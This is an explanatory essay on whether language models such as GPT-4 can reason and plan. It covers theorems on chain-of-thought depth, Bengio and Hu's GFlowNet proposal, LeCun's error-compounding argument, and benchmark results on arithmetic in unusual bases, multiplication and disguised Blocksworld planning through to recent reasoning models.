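### One expression, two ways of answering

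In the expression ((2 × 3 + 1) × 2 − 4) × 5, each operation after the first depends on the previous result, and the results are 6, 7, 14, 10 and 50. The answer "50" is normally a single token, so a model that has to answer immediately must do all five operations in one pass. If each layer could do one operation, five layers would be enough, but an expression with 200 operations nested in the same way would need more than GPT-3's 96 layers.

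A model that may write out steps can begin with ((6 + 1) × 2 − 4) × 5, then write (7 × 2 − 4) × 5, (14 − 4) × 5, 10 × 5 and finally 50. Each line takes one easy operation and some copying. An expression with 200 operations requires more lines but no more layers.

One operation per layer is too pessimistic, though, because a network can combine instructions before it knows the number they apply to. The expression starts with 2 and applies three instructions: 3*x* + 1, 2*x* − 4 and 5*x*. A network can merge the first two into 6*x* − 2, then merge that with 5*x* to get 30*x* − 10, which is 50 when *x* is 2. In a long expression, it could merge all the neighbouring pairs at once. Each round would halve the number of instructions, so 200 of them would take only eight rounds. The depth needed still grows with the length of the calculation, but much more slowly.

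### What the theorems of 2023 proved

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that a network eventually needs more layers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions in one pass as the expressions get longer. For any fixed number of layers, there is a length at which the network can no longer answer every expression in one pass, even if its width grows as a fixed power of the length.

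The proof assumes that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, as real machines do. Instead of ordinary arithmetic, it uses arithmetic on a clock with a prime number of hours, so that every number is one token. Most importantly, it depends on an unproved conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. TC⁰ is roughly the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. For NC¹, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as it does in the merging trick. Researchers widely believe that the extra depth helps. But as of August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta surveyed the field in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, nobody had ruled out even the more extreme possibility that TC⁰ contains all of P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows like a power of the input's length.

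The theorem does not give the length at which a network starts to fail, so it explains only part of GPT-4's behavior. Even if each round of merging took four layers, 96 layers would in principle be enough for more than 16 million instructions. When a model of that depth fails on an expression with 20 operations, the more likely explanation is that it didn't learn the merging trick in training.

Feng and colleagues proved the positive half of the result without relying on a conjecture. They constructed a five-layer network that writes out a correct solution for every expression up to any chosen length. As that length increases, its width stays the same, although some of its connection strengths have to grow. The network succeeds because the calculation runs through the same five layers again for every token. They also showed that such networks can do dynamic programming, a standard method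 that solves a large problem by solving smaller overlapping ones in the right order. Dynamic programming can, for example, find the fewest edits that turn one word into another.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how many steps a network with limited precision has to write. Some of their results also assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales numbers between layers.

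| Steps written before the answer | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a network of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic in the input's length | About 10 | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to the input's length | About 1,000 | Among others, every problem that a simple step-by-step machine solves in proportional time |
| Any fixed power of the input's length | 1,000,000, if the power is 2 | Exactly the problems in P |

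One example is a shell game with five cups, where the task is to track the ball through a long list of swaps and give its final position. Under the same conjecture, no network of fixed depth can do this in one pass for lists of every length. Such a network can do it by writing down the ball's position after each swap. A handful of steps is not enough, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. For some problems, the chain of thought must be about as long as the question. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) lists multiplication among them, at least for a simplified kind of attention.

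Making the model bigger does not remove the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal argued in an earlier paper, *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), that the limit comes from a design that processes all the input tokens at the same time. Developers need that parallelism to train on enormous amounts of text, so any massively scaled-up model is likely to have a similar limit.

### Bengio and Hu's diagnosis

The theorems concern the number of steps a network can take. Bengio and Hu's complaint that one network had to do two jobs is separate and depends on their definition of reasoning. They took reasoning to be knowledge plus inference and wrote it as P(solution | query, knowledge), the probability of each possible solution given the question and what one knows. Reasoning then means finding solutions with a high probability. If the question is how to make fluffy brioche, the knowledge consists of facts about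 baking, and a solution is a recipe consistent with them. Very few of the vast number of possible recipes meet that condition.

The knowledge, or world model, should be compact. Of the many models that fit the data, the simplest is the most likely to hold in a new situation, whereas a large network has room to memorise coincidences in the data. But inference means searching through an enormous number of combinations, and a larger network approximates that search better. A language model stores knowledge and performs inference with the same connections, trained on the same text. Bengio and Hu thought this could produce a model that answers fluently but contains a needlessly complicated world model, and so fails on unfamiliar questions.

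Bengio and Hu's remedy relied on amortised inference, in which a network learns, during long and computationally intensive training, to give quickly the answers that a search would have found. They compared it to a scientist who studies for two decades and then answers hard questions in her field much faster. They wanted to keep a compact world model separate and use it to train a very large inference network, by generating an unlimited number of questions and checking the network's answers against the world model. Real data would no longer limit the number of practice questions, so even a huge network would have little opportunity to memorise them.

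AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had already learned Go in much this way, using the rules as its world model and practicing against itself. But it still searched when it played, so training had not made search unnecessary.

Bengio and Hu proposed using a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which Bengio's laboratory developed, as the inference machine. It should propose every good solution, not only the best one, with a frequency proportional to its score. Suppose a street is wet and the world model scores the possible explanations as 6 for rain, 3 for a street-cleaning lorry and 1 for a burst pipe. A GFlowNet should then propose rain 60% of the time, the lorry 30% and the pipe 10%.

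The network builds its proposals in stages, choosing each branch in proportion to the flow assigned to it. If ten units of flow enter, six go to "the water fell from the sky" and four to "somebody or something on the ground released it". Those four then divide into three for the lorry and one for the pipe, so the network reaches the lorry with probability 4/10 × 3/4 = 30%.

Anyone can add up the scores of three explanations, but no computer could do it for as many explanations as there are possible paragraphs. Training avoids the sum by adjusting the network's estimates until the flow into each junction equals the flow out of it and the flow that reaches each end equals that solution's score. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) describes the principle as turning a sum that nobody can calculate into a training task, after which one pass through the network gives an approximation.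 In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), Hu and his colleagues used a language model as the flow network. Its junctions were tokens, and it built the hidden reasoning between a question and its answer.

The diagnosis is a plausible but unproved explanation of why the models of 2023 failed. Its weakest step is the worry about memorising, because networks with far more parameters than training examples often do well on new cases. The theorems also weigh against the idea that holding a problem's rules and searching for its solution have to be done separately. Feng and colleagues' networks do both with the same few layers, as long as they can write out intermediate steps. A single network can therefore do both in principle, though it might not learn to do so from ordinary text.

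Amortisation also has a limit. A network of fixed depth cannot do a long calculation with no shortcut in one pass, however much it is trained. GFlowNets avoid this limit because they too build their solutions over many passes.

### Do errors have to compound?

LeCun argued that language models could not be repaired because every extra token is another chance to go wrong. In posts reproduced on a Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he let *e* be the probability that any one token leaves the "tree" of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time and one of 300 tokens about 5%. He wrote that training could shrink *e* but could not eliminate the problem. Demin records the same formula in *Objective-Driven AI*, his notes on LeCun's keynote at MIT in July 2023.

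Even if LeCun's formula is right, writing out steps can make a model more accurate, because the single token of an immediate answer can be far more error-prone than the tokens of a written solution. For example, a model might be right 5% of the time when it answers a problem at once, but be able to solve it by writing 50 easy tokens with an error rate of 0.01 each. By the formula, it would then be right about 60% of the time.

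The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that a transformer looks back over its own output, so its errors are not independent, and cites evidence that error rates fall at certain points in a text. Suppose a model has a 0.01 probability of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a 0.2 probability of correcting itself at each later token. In a long answer, it will be on the right track about 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or 95%, of the time, and this share will not keep falling as the answer gets longer. A post from Stanford, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), accepts LeCun's algebra and examines whether trained systems fit his assumptions.

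LeCun could reply that a text containing a mistake and its correction never left the tree of correct answers. The formula would then hold only if *e* meant the rate of mistakes that the model never repairs. There is no reason to expect that rate to stay constant, because it could fall as a model got better at checking its work.

Dependence between errors can also make accuracy worse. On the repetitive tasks in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a length between 7 and 344, depending on the model and the task, and then collapsed faster than LeCun's formula predicts. An older result is closer to the formula. In a 2021 test of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, the pass rate fell by a factor of two to three with each operation that the researchers added to the task, according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps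 and When It Hurts* (2026).

Whether errors compound therefore depends on whether a model can notice its own mistakes, one of the abilities that Bengio told Griffiths the machines lacked. LeCun was describing a real weakness of the models of 2023, but he had not shown that it was permanent. According to *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), he conceded that a planner or a chain of thought on top of the model could solve the problem. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the independence of errors was a strong assumption. He still put the slogan "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" on his slides for a talk at Harvard (LeCun, 2024), and he repeated it in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

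### Learning to use the steps

A network may be able to represent a procedure but never learn it, as Merrill and Sabharwal noted about their own constructions. Feng and colleagues tested whether networks do learn such procedures by training small ones from scratch on a million examples per task. With worked steps in the examples, three layers were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on all four tasks. Networks trained only on questions and answers mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers. A network trained on expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18, so it had not just memorised its examples. But the worked solutions were all clear and in the same format, which models trained on ordinary text don't get.

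In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which a network sees no worked steps and is rewarded only for a correct final answer. The network receives the links of two chains in scrambled order, along with a starting point, and must find the end of the chain containing that point. Under the usual conjecture, no network of fixed depth can always answer in one pass, but a single layer can do it by writing down one link after another. They proved that rewarding only the final answer leads a simplified one-layer network to this method, provided that enough of the training puzzles start near the end of a chain. Without these easier puzzles, the network learns practically nothing even after exponentially long training.

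The reason is roughly that a beginner can solve an easy puzzle with one lucky step, which the reward then reinforces. In a long puzzle, a beginner reaches one end or the other more or less by chance, so the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good. Experiments with full-sized language models on mathematics problems were consistent with the theory. Developers were already training models with such rewards when the paper appeared, so it explains the method's success but did not predict it.

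*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that a chain of thought only constrains a model to imitate the form of worked solutions in its training text. That may describe how a model learns to write out steps, but it is a weaker objection to the result, since a model that correctly imitates long multiplication on new numbers has multiplied them. The sceptics' case would be strong if the imitation failed on problems unlike those in training, which can be tested.

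No single length of chain is enough for every problem. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that allowing more steps always makes some new problems solvable. For example, if the number of steps allowed grows as the square of the input's length, raising the exponent from 2 to 2.1 is enough. The proof applies to idealized networks that never make errors. For real models, *Reasoning about Reasoning* cites a finding that longer chains were associated with lower accuracy on mathematical and scientific questions, although that could be because models write more when questions are harder.

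The theory supports Bengio's claim (c) for answers in one pass, because wider layers do not remove the limit and extra layers only postpone it. It gives much less support to the idea that the models needed a new architecture. Some designs run the network's internal state through the same layers repeatedly without writing any words, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares them with written steps. But GPT-4 could already, in principle, get round the limit by reading its own output. Bengio's June 2023 hypothesis, the same kind of network with a different training objective, therefore fits the theorems better than the separate world model that he and Hu had proposed in March. The theorems do not rule out that more text and ordinary training would eventually have taught the models to use their steps well, in which case only scale was missing.

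## Controlled tests of GPT-4's planning and reasoning

In principle, GPT-4 could solve a long problem by writing out its steps. In 2023, several groups tested how well it had learned to do this by giving it many problems and counting the correct answers.

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the year's most famous paper on GPT-4, reported unsystematic trials of an early version of the model by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. People remember the paper for its praise of GPT-4, which could, for example, write code that draws recognisable objects and manipulate melodies without any special training in music. But its section on limitations reports that GPT-4 planned poorly and, like Bengio, credits the model with something like fast thinking but not slow thinking. Bubeck and his colleagues therefore accepted the substance of claims (a) and (b). Their evidence consisted mostly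 of examples, though, from which we can learn no more about success rates than from Hinton's painting puzzle. Konstantine Arkoudas's position paper *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, from the same year, has the same weakness, though it reaches the opposite verdict.

### Telling reasoning from recall

A model that correctly answers 27 + 62 = 89 may have seen that sum in its training text, learned to add only in base ten, or learned a general method that would also work in other number systems. The answer is 89 in every case, so we can't tell from it which of these happened.

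Writing new questions prevents a model from relying on memorized answers, but it can still use a memorized procedure for questions of that type. To detect this, testers can change a rule, rename parts of the problem, or make the problem longer than any the model is likely to have seen in training. A model that uses a general method should still be able to solve the changed problems.

Test questions that leak into the training data make a model look better than it is. The possibility of a leak, a common objection to test results, is therefore a good reason to distrust a high score, but it can't explain a low one.

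### Trick questions

For the Stanford tests, reported in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 200 new questions to guard against models recalling the answers. They modelled 150 of them on the three puzzles in Frederick's test. Each of the other 50 hides a false assumption, as in "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?"

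In one of the price puzzles, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker costs $80, but GPT-3 answered $160. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski also gave the questions to 455 people. The results on the 150 puzzles were as follows.

| | Correct answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, latest version | 5% | 80% |
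| People | 38% | 55% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4, told to give the shortest possible answer | 88% | 10% |

The 96% is higher than the nearly 80% in Reese's article, but Reese's figure may count only correct answers that came with written steps.

GPT-3 could do the arithmetic in the price puzzles but was misled by their wording. In an earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed the phrase "more than" from the puzzles, and GPT-3 then got all of them right. Smaller models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer because they hardly understood the question. GPT-1, for example, answered one puzzle with "a lot". As the models grew, the tempting answer rose from under 5% of answers to between 70% and 90% for the largest versions of GPT-3,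 then suddenly became rare with ChatGPT.

The last row of the table is the most informative, because it shows that GPT-4 hardly needed to deliberate. Every price puzzle can be solved by subtracting the difference from the total and halving the result, as in (200 − 40) ÷ 2 = 80, and one forward pass is enough for that. GPT-3 solved none of these puzzles unaided but could learn the method from examples, solving 78% after reading 30 solved puzzles in its prompt. GPT-4 may therefore have learned methods for puzzles of this type in training, and testing it on reworded puzzles doesn't rule that out.

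Hagendorff and colleagues credit the chat models with "well developed intuitions". This is strong evidence for claim (a), and it fits Hinton's picture of people and machines as analogy-makers equally well. It has little bearing on claim (b), because GPT-4 could nearly pass the test without writing any steps, which makes it a poor test of deliberation.

GPT-4's 96% score also left later models almost no room to improve on these puzzles. Later models can still fall for other trick questions, as the riddle about Sally's sisters showed.

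### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a rule in each. One task was adding two-digit numbers, which they posed in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 as well as the usual base 10.

In base nine the digits run from 0 to 8, and the second column from the right counts nines. To add 27 and 62, we start with the right-hand column, where 7 + 2 is nine, written 10 in base nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is also nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100. We can check this in base ten, where 27 becomes 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 becomes 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, which is 9 × 9, or 100 in base nine. A model that defaults to base ten will answer 89, which isn't a valid base-nine number because base nine has no digit 9.

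The method is the same as in base ten except for when to carry. Wu and colleagues similarly altered other familiar tasks. They had models run programs in an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, find chords on a guitar with retuned strings, and draw logical conclusions from premises that contradict common sense.

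A model might fail at base nine because it ignored the instruction. To check this, Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question that depends on the same rule, such as which number comes next (in base nine, 30 follows 28). GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

The tests covered GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2. All four did substantially worse under the changed rule, whether or not the prompt included "Let's think step by step". In some cases arithmetic accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models still did better than chance on most of the changed tasks.

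The models were better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarely used. As the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much less in base ten than in the other bases. In the logic task, all the models did better when the premises were true in the real world, although the truth of the premises doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows from them.

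Wu and colleagues concede that an unfamiliar base may be slightly harder in itself, since sums in base nine tend to have more digits and base eleven needs an extra symbol. But that can't be the main explanation. Familiarity predicts the errors better than difficulty does, because the models made fewer errors in base eight, where sums are longer still, and in base sixteen, which needs six extra symbols.

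"Reasoning or Reciting?" acknowledges that the question in its title has no clean answer. Models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the changed version too, so some of what they had learned carried over. This is the clearest case of a result that fits both Hinton's view and Bengio's. GPT-4 could do some reasoning, as Hinton said, because a model that only recited would not beat chance on the changed tasks. But it lost more accuracy than a model with a reliable method would have, as Bengio said. The result also fits Bengio and Hu's diagnosis but doesn't confirm it, because any system that learns mostly from base-ten sums might be worse at sums in other bases.

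Base arithmetic has since become much easier for models. In a small experiment in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), both GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in every base tested. GPT-4o is a later ordinary model, while o1-mini is an early reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses Wu and colleagues' prompt and prints some replies to the problem 66 + 50 in base seven. They include a column-by-column addition that reaches the correct answer, 146, and a check that converts both numbers to base ten (48 + 35 = 83). Checking an answer by a second method is close to what Bengio meant by System 2, but printed examples don't show how often models do it.

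Wording can still mislead a reasoning model. *Semantic Deception* (2025) describes a test in which o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, had to add 34,825 and 6,071 in a question with distracting content. The model worked out that it should add them but answered 9,496 instead of 40,896. The paper acknowledges that this is a single example.

### Longer multiplications

Another way to test for a general method is to lengthen the problem. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) did this with multiplication. They represented each calculation as a graph with every intermediate result as a node, so they could count the steps and see how the results depended on each other. For 7 × 49, the steps are 7 × 9 = 63 (write 3, carry 6), then 7 × 4 = 28, then 28 + 6 = 34, and the answer is 343. Besides the additions, long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and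 25 for two five-digit numbers.

GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%. Bengio had said that ChatGPT usually failed at three-digit arithmetic, so his "little experiment" made it look a little worse than it was. With longer numbers, accuracy fell to nearly zero. It also fell to nearly zero on larger versions of two other tasks, a logic puzzle about matching owners and pets to houses, and a problem about choosing numbers from a list to get the highest total without choosing two that are next to each other.

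GPT-4's accuracy fell more steeply than a constant error rate would predict. If it made independent mistakes at the same rate in each single-digit product, 59% accuracy on problems with nine products would mean that it got about 94% of the products right. It should then get 0.94²⁵, or a little over 20%, of the problems with 25 products right. It got almost none right, so something got worse as the problems grew, such as its ability to keep track of which intermediate results belonged together.

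Dziri and colleagues also looked at which digits the models got right when the answer as a whole was wrong. In 347 × 628 = 217,916, the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, since 7 × 8 = 56 ends in 6. The first digit follows from the rough size, since 350 × 630 is about 220,000. The middle digits need nearly the whole calculation. As expected, the models had learned these shortcuts, so they tended to get the first and last digits right. This is a good illustration of Bengio's "impulsive machines".

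Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It then answered new questions of the sizes it had practised almost perfectly, but failed on larger ones. Training it on full worked solutions did not change this. They also continued training far beyond the point where progress had stopped, in case a general method appeared late. They spent $50,000 on this training with answers alone and $40,000 with worked solutions, but no general method appeared.

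This is some evidence for claim (c), because GPT-3 still could not handle longer problems after training on more data of the same kind. But the experiment did not test a larger model, so it provides no direct evidence about scale. The result is also in some tension with that of Feng and colleagues, whose small networks learned from worked solutions to handle somewhat longer expressions than those in their training. The format of the solutions and the training method evidently matter a great deal.

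Dziri and colleagues went further, arguing that writing one token after another posed a fundamental problem that telling the model to work step by step could not solve. This was a reasonable description of GPT-4 but wrong as a forecast. GPT-5 also writes one token after another, yet in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), it got 97.8% of multiplications right to 15 significant digits when it could reason as long as possible, compared with only 14.2% with minimal reasoning.

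Not every reasoning model was as good, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 42.2% with maximal reasoning. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right without written steps, but even frontier models still can't do five-digit ones this way. The limit without written steps has risen by about one digit since 2023, and written steps account for most of the improvement.

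### Stacking blocks

Planning is difficult in a different way from multiplication, because the planner has to choose the steps instead of following a fixed procedure. The usual test is Blocksworld, which AI researchers have used for decades. Coloured blocks stand on a table or on one another, and a hand can hold one block at a time. A typical prompt, such as one printed in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), lists four actions: pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another, put a block down on the table, and stack a block on another. The hand can't take a block that has something on top of it.

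Suppose the blue block is on the red block and the yellow block is next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with red on yellow and yellow on blue. A correct plan has six actions:

1. Unstack blue from red.
2. Put blue down.
3. Pick up yellow.
4. Stack yellow on blue.
5. Pick up red.
6. Stack red on yellow.

After the second action, red and yellow are both free. A good planner moves yellow onto blue before putting red on yellow. Putting red on yellow immediately is tempting because it achieves half of the goal, but red would then have to come off again before yellow could move onto blue.

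Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements and five have 501, so a conventional planning program solves such problems instantly by searching. People also find these problems fairly easy.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 600 problems with three to five blocks. They translated its answers into a formal language and ran them through VAL, a program that checks plans. VAL starts from the initial arrangement, checks that each action is allowed before applying it, and then checks that the final arrangement meets the goal. Any plan that works counts as correct, even if it is longer than necessary, and no human has to judge the answers.

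GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 problems (34%) after seeing one solved example. GPT-3.5 solved 37 and the original GPT-3 solved 6. In a second domain, delivering packages by truck and aeroplane, GPT-4 solved 28 of 200.

Many of the failed plans broke the rules of the blocks world. Valmeekam and colleagues also graded the plans under relaxed rules, with every action always possible and no action undoing what an earlier one had achieved. Even then, about 39% of the plans missed the goal. Roughly another quarter of all plans reached it only under the relaxed rules. Bengio's complaint about missing world models fits these cases well, since the prompt stated the rules and GPT-4 still did not apply them consistently.

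Valmeekam and colleagues then disguised the problems by changing the names but keeping the rules, so that "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and an empty hand became "harmony". Drew McDermott had introduced this trick at a planning competition in 1998 to ensure that the competing programs did not rely on names. The renamed problems are identical to the originals for a conventional planner.

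When the problems used misleading names like "feast", GPT-4's score fell from 206 problems to 26 with one example, and from 210 to 1 with none. Such names may be unfair because they pull a language model towards the wrong associations, but GPT-4 did even worse when Valmeekam and colleagues used random strings of letters and digits instead. It solved 12 problems with an example and none without.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a follow-up test in which GPT-4's prompt included a key for translating the strange names back. GPT-4 was good at translation, so if the names were the only obstacle, the key should have restored its score to about a third, but it scored 10%.

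The authors concluded that GPT-4 was matching patterns rather than reasoning. Its drop in performance under new names does show that most of its success depended on familiar words. But GPT-4 may still have done some reasoning on the plain version, since people also reason better about familiar things, and it solved a third of the plain problems, far more than guessing would achieve. The plain-version results fit Hinton's "simple reasoning" as well as they fit Bengio's unreliable reasoning. The drop under new names fits Bengio's view much better, and is the strongest single piece of evidence from 2023 for claim (b).

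### Prompts and people

GPT-4's scores in the tests by Valmeekam and colleagues depended partly on how the problems were worded. When the problems were in a formal planning language instead of English, GPT-4's score without an example halved, from 210 to 106. A more detailed prompt did not help. When the prompt included an example that explained why each action was possible and described the blocks after it, GPT-4 solved 214 of the plain problems, hardly more than before, and 54 of the disguised ones (9%).

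Wu and colleagues similarly included up to 16 worked additions in the prompt. This reduced the gap between base ten and the other bases, but the improvement levelled off and a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16. They acknowledge that a better prompt may exist.

This objection is strong against the claim that GPT-4 could not reason, but much weaker against claim (b). If restating the same problem in a different notation halves a model's success rate, it seems fair to call the model unreliable.

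Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 plain problems that GPT-4 had failed and used VAL to give it feedback on the errors in its plans, up to 15 times per problem. GPT-4 solved 41 of them, after fewer than four rounds on average, though some of the gain may have come from having more attempts. With the same feedback, it solved only 5 of 50 disguised problems. GPT-4 could often repair a plan when the names were familiar and something else had found the mistake, but it was poor at finding the mistake itself. Valmeekam and colleagues cite their own related work, in which models were no better at checking plans than at writing them.

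The other common objection is that people fail too. When 50 people each tried one of the plain Blocksworld problems, 39 (78%) solved it, 35 of them with the shortest possible plan. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 65% to 87%, but even the low end is roughly twice GPT-4's rate.

However, nobody in that study gave people the disguised version. Someone who has to "feast" one object from another to restore "harmony" would presumably be slower and make more mistakes. Wu and colleagues suggest that people would cope with changed rules if they had plenty of time, and I expect most readers could do the base-nine sum above with a pencil. But this is a hypothesis, and the 2023 studies don't show how much of GPT-4's drop was specific to machines.

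GPT-4 scored 96% on the trick questions, compared with 38% for people, but about 35% on Blocksworld, compared with 78% for people. The trick questions need one good idea and a line of arithmetic, while Blocksworld needs a sequence of choices that each fit the current state of the blocks. Taken together, the results are about what one would expect of a system with excellent intuition and poor deliberation. The two studies tested different groups of people, and the tests differ in other ways too, so it would be a mistake to read much into the exact figures.

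### The planning tests since 2023

In September 2024, a week after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview the same 600 block problems. It solved 587 of them (97.8%). The best ordinary model they had tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6%.

o1-preview still did much worse when the names were changed. It solved 52.8% of the problems with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random ones, compared with 97.8% on the plain version. Even with random names, it did slightly better than GPT-4 had done on the plain version. It also still did poorly on long problems, solving only 23.6% of 110 plain problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions.

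Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding a condition to the goal. o1-preview recognised 27 of them as unsolvable, which earlier models had almost never done, but it produced complete and necessarily wrong plans for 54. Bengio's complaint that the machines could not tell when they were unsure therefore still held for o1-preview. The model cost about $42 per 100 problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4. A conventional planner running on a personal computer solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each.

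Reasoning models did not always do well on renamed problems. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), one medium-sized model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1 solved 81% of plain block problems and 8% of renamed ones. Another medium-sized model, QwQ-32B, did very well on both, but its successful solutions to the renamed problems were typically 15,000 or 20,000 tokens long.

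Ordinary models also remain sensitive to names, although less so than GPT-4 was. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) repeatedly gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, the same 40 block problems, replacing more of the names with meaningless ones each time. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with all the names intact to 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. The sample is small and the problems are easy, with no solution longer than about ten actions. But only the vocabulary changed, so it must have caused the drop.

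Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran the hardest recent test, in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, so that no model could have seen them, and checked every plan with the plan validator VAL. The block problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the 2023 test. They compared the models with the best conventional planners, which had half an hour per problem.

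| Problems solved out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when the names were random, whereas GPT-4's performance had collapsed. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's written reasoning and found that in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, it often recognised the familiar puzzle behind the random names, so memory may have helped it there. It never recognised the puzzles in the other four. Yet its score fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 where it recognised the puzzle and from 141 to 134 where it didn't. If it had relied mainly on memory, it should have lost many more problems in the domains it didn't recognise.

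Conventional planners still use a tiny fraction of the computing power that language models need, and they are clearly better at finding the shortest plan rather than any plan that works.

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 of the disguised block problems in each of three runs. Gemini 3 Flash got 97%, but GPT-5.4, a newer model than GPT-5, got only 33%, which looks out of line. GPT-5.4 also got 5% on a trip-planning test where Gemini 3 Flash got 98%, so I suspect the way they ran it held it back. They also had another language model grade the answers against a reference solution, which is less trustworthy than VAL because a planning problem can have many correct solutions. When GPT-5.4 only translated each problem into formal rules and a conventional planner did the searching, the combination got 100%, so GPT-5.4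 could get the rules right. This arrangement is a crude version of the separation Bengio and Hu wanted.

The table from Corrêa and colleagues also bears on claim (c). GPT-4.1, an ordinary model that OpenAI released in 2025, two years after GPT-4, still solved none of the problems with random names. GPT-5, released a few months later, solved 152. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement probably came from OpenAI training GPT-5 specifically for problems that require reasoning. If so, a change of method made the difference, as Bengio had predicted. But OpenAI has not disclosed either model's size or training data, so greater scale may have contributed too.

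## Looking inside networks for world models and plans

When GPT-4 tried to pick up a block with another on top, it may have lacked an accurate internal picture of the blocks, or it may have had one and failed to use it. Counting correct answers can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters because Bengio thought language models lacked a world model, while Hinton spoke as if they had one. Several groups therefore used two techniques to examine the numbers inside the networks.

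A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. If the probe is right about new cases, the activity contains the information, but the network may never use it. For example, if the activity records which country a city is in, a probe could estimate the city's latitude from that, even if latitude played no part in the network's output. Researchers therefore also use interventions, in which they change the activity while the network runs and check whether the output changes to match.

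### A network that learned Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tried both techniques on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

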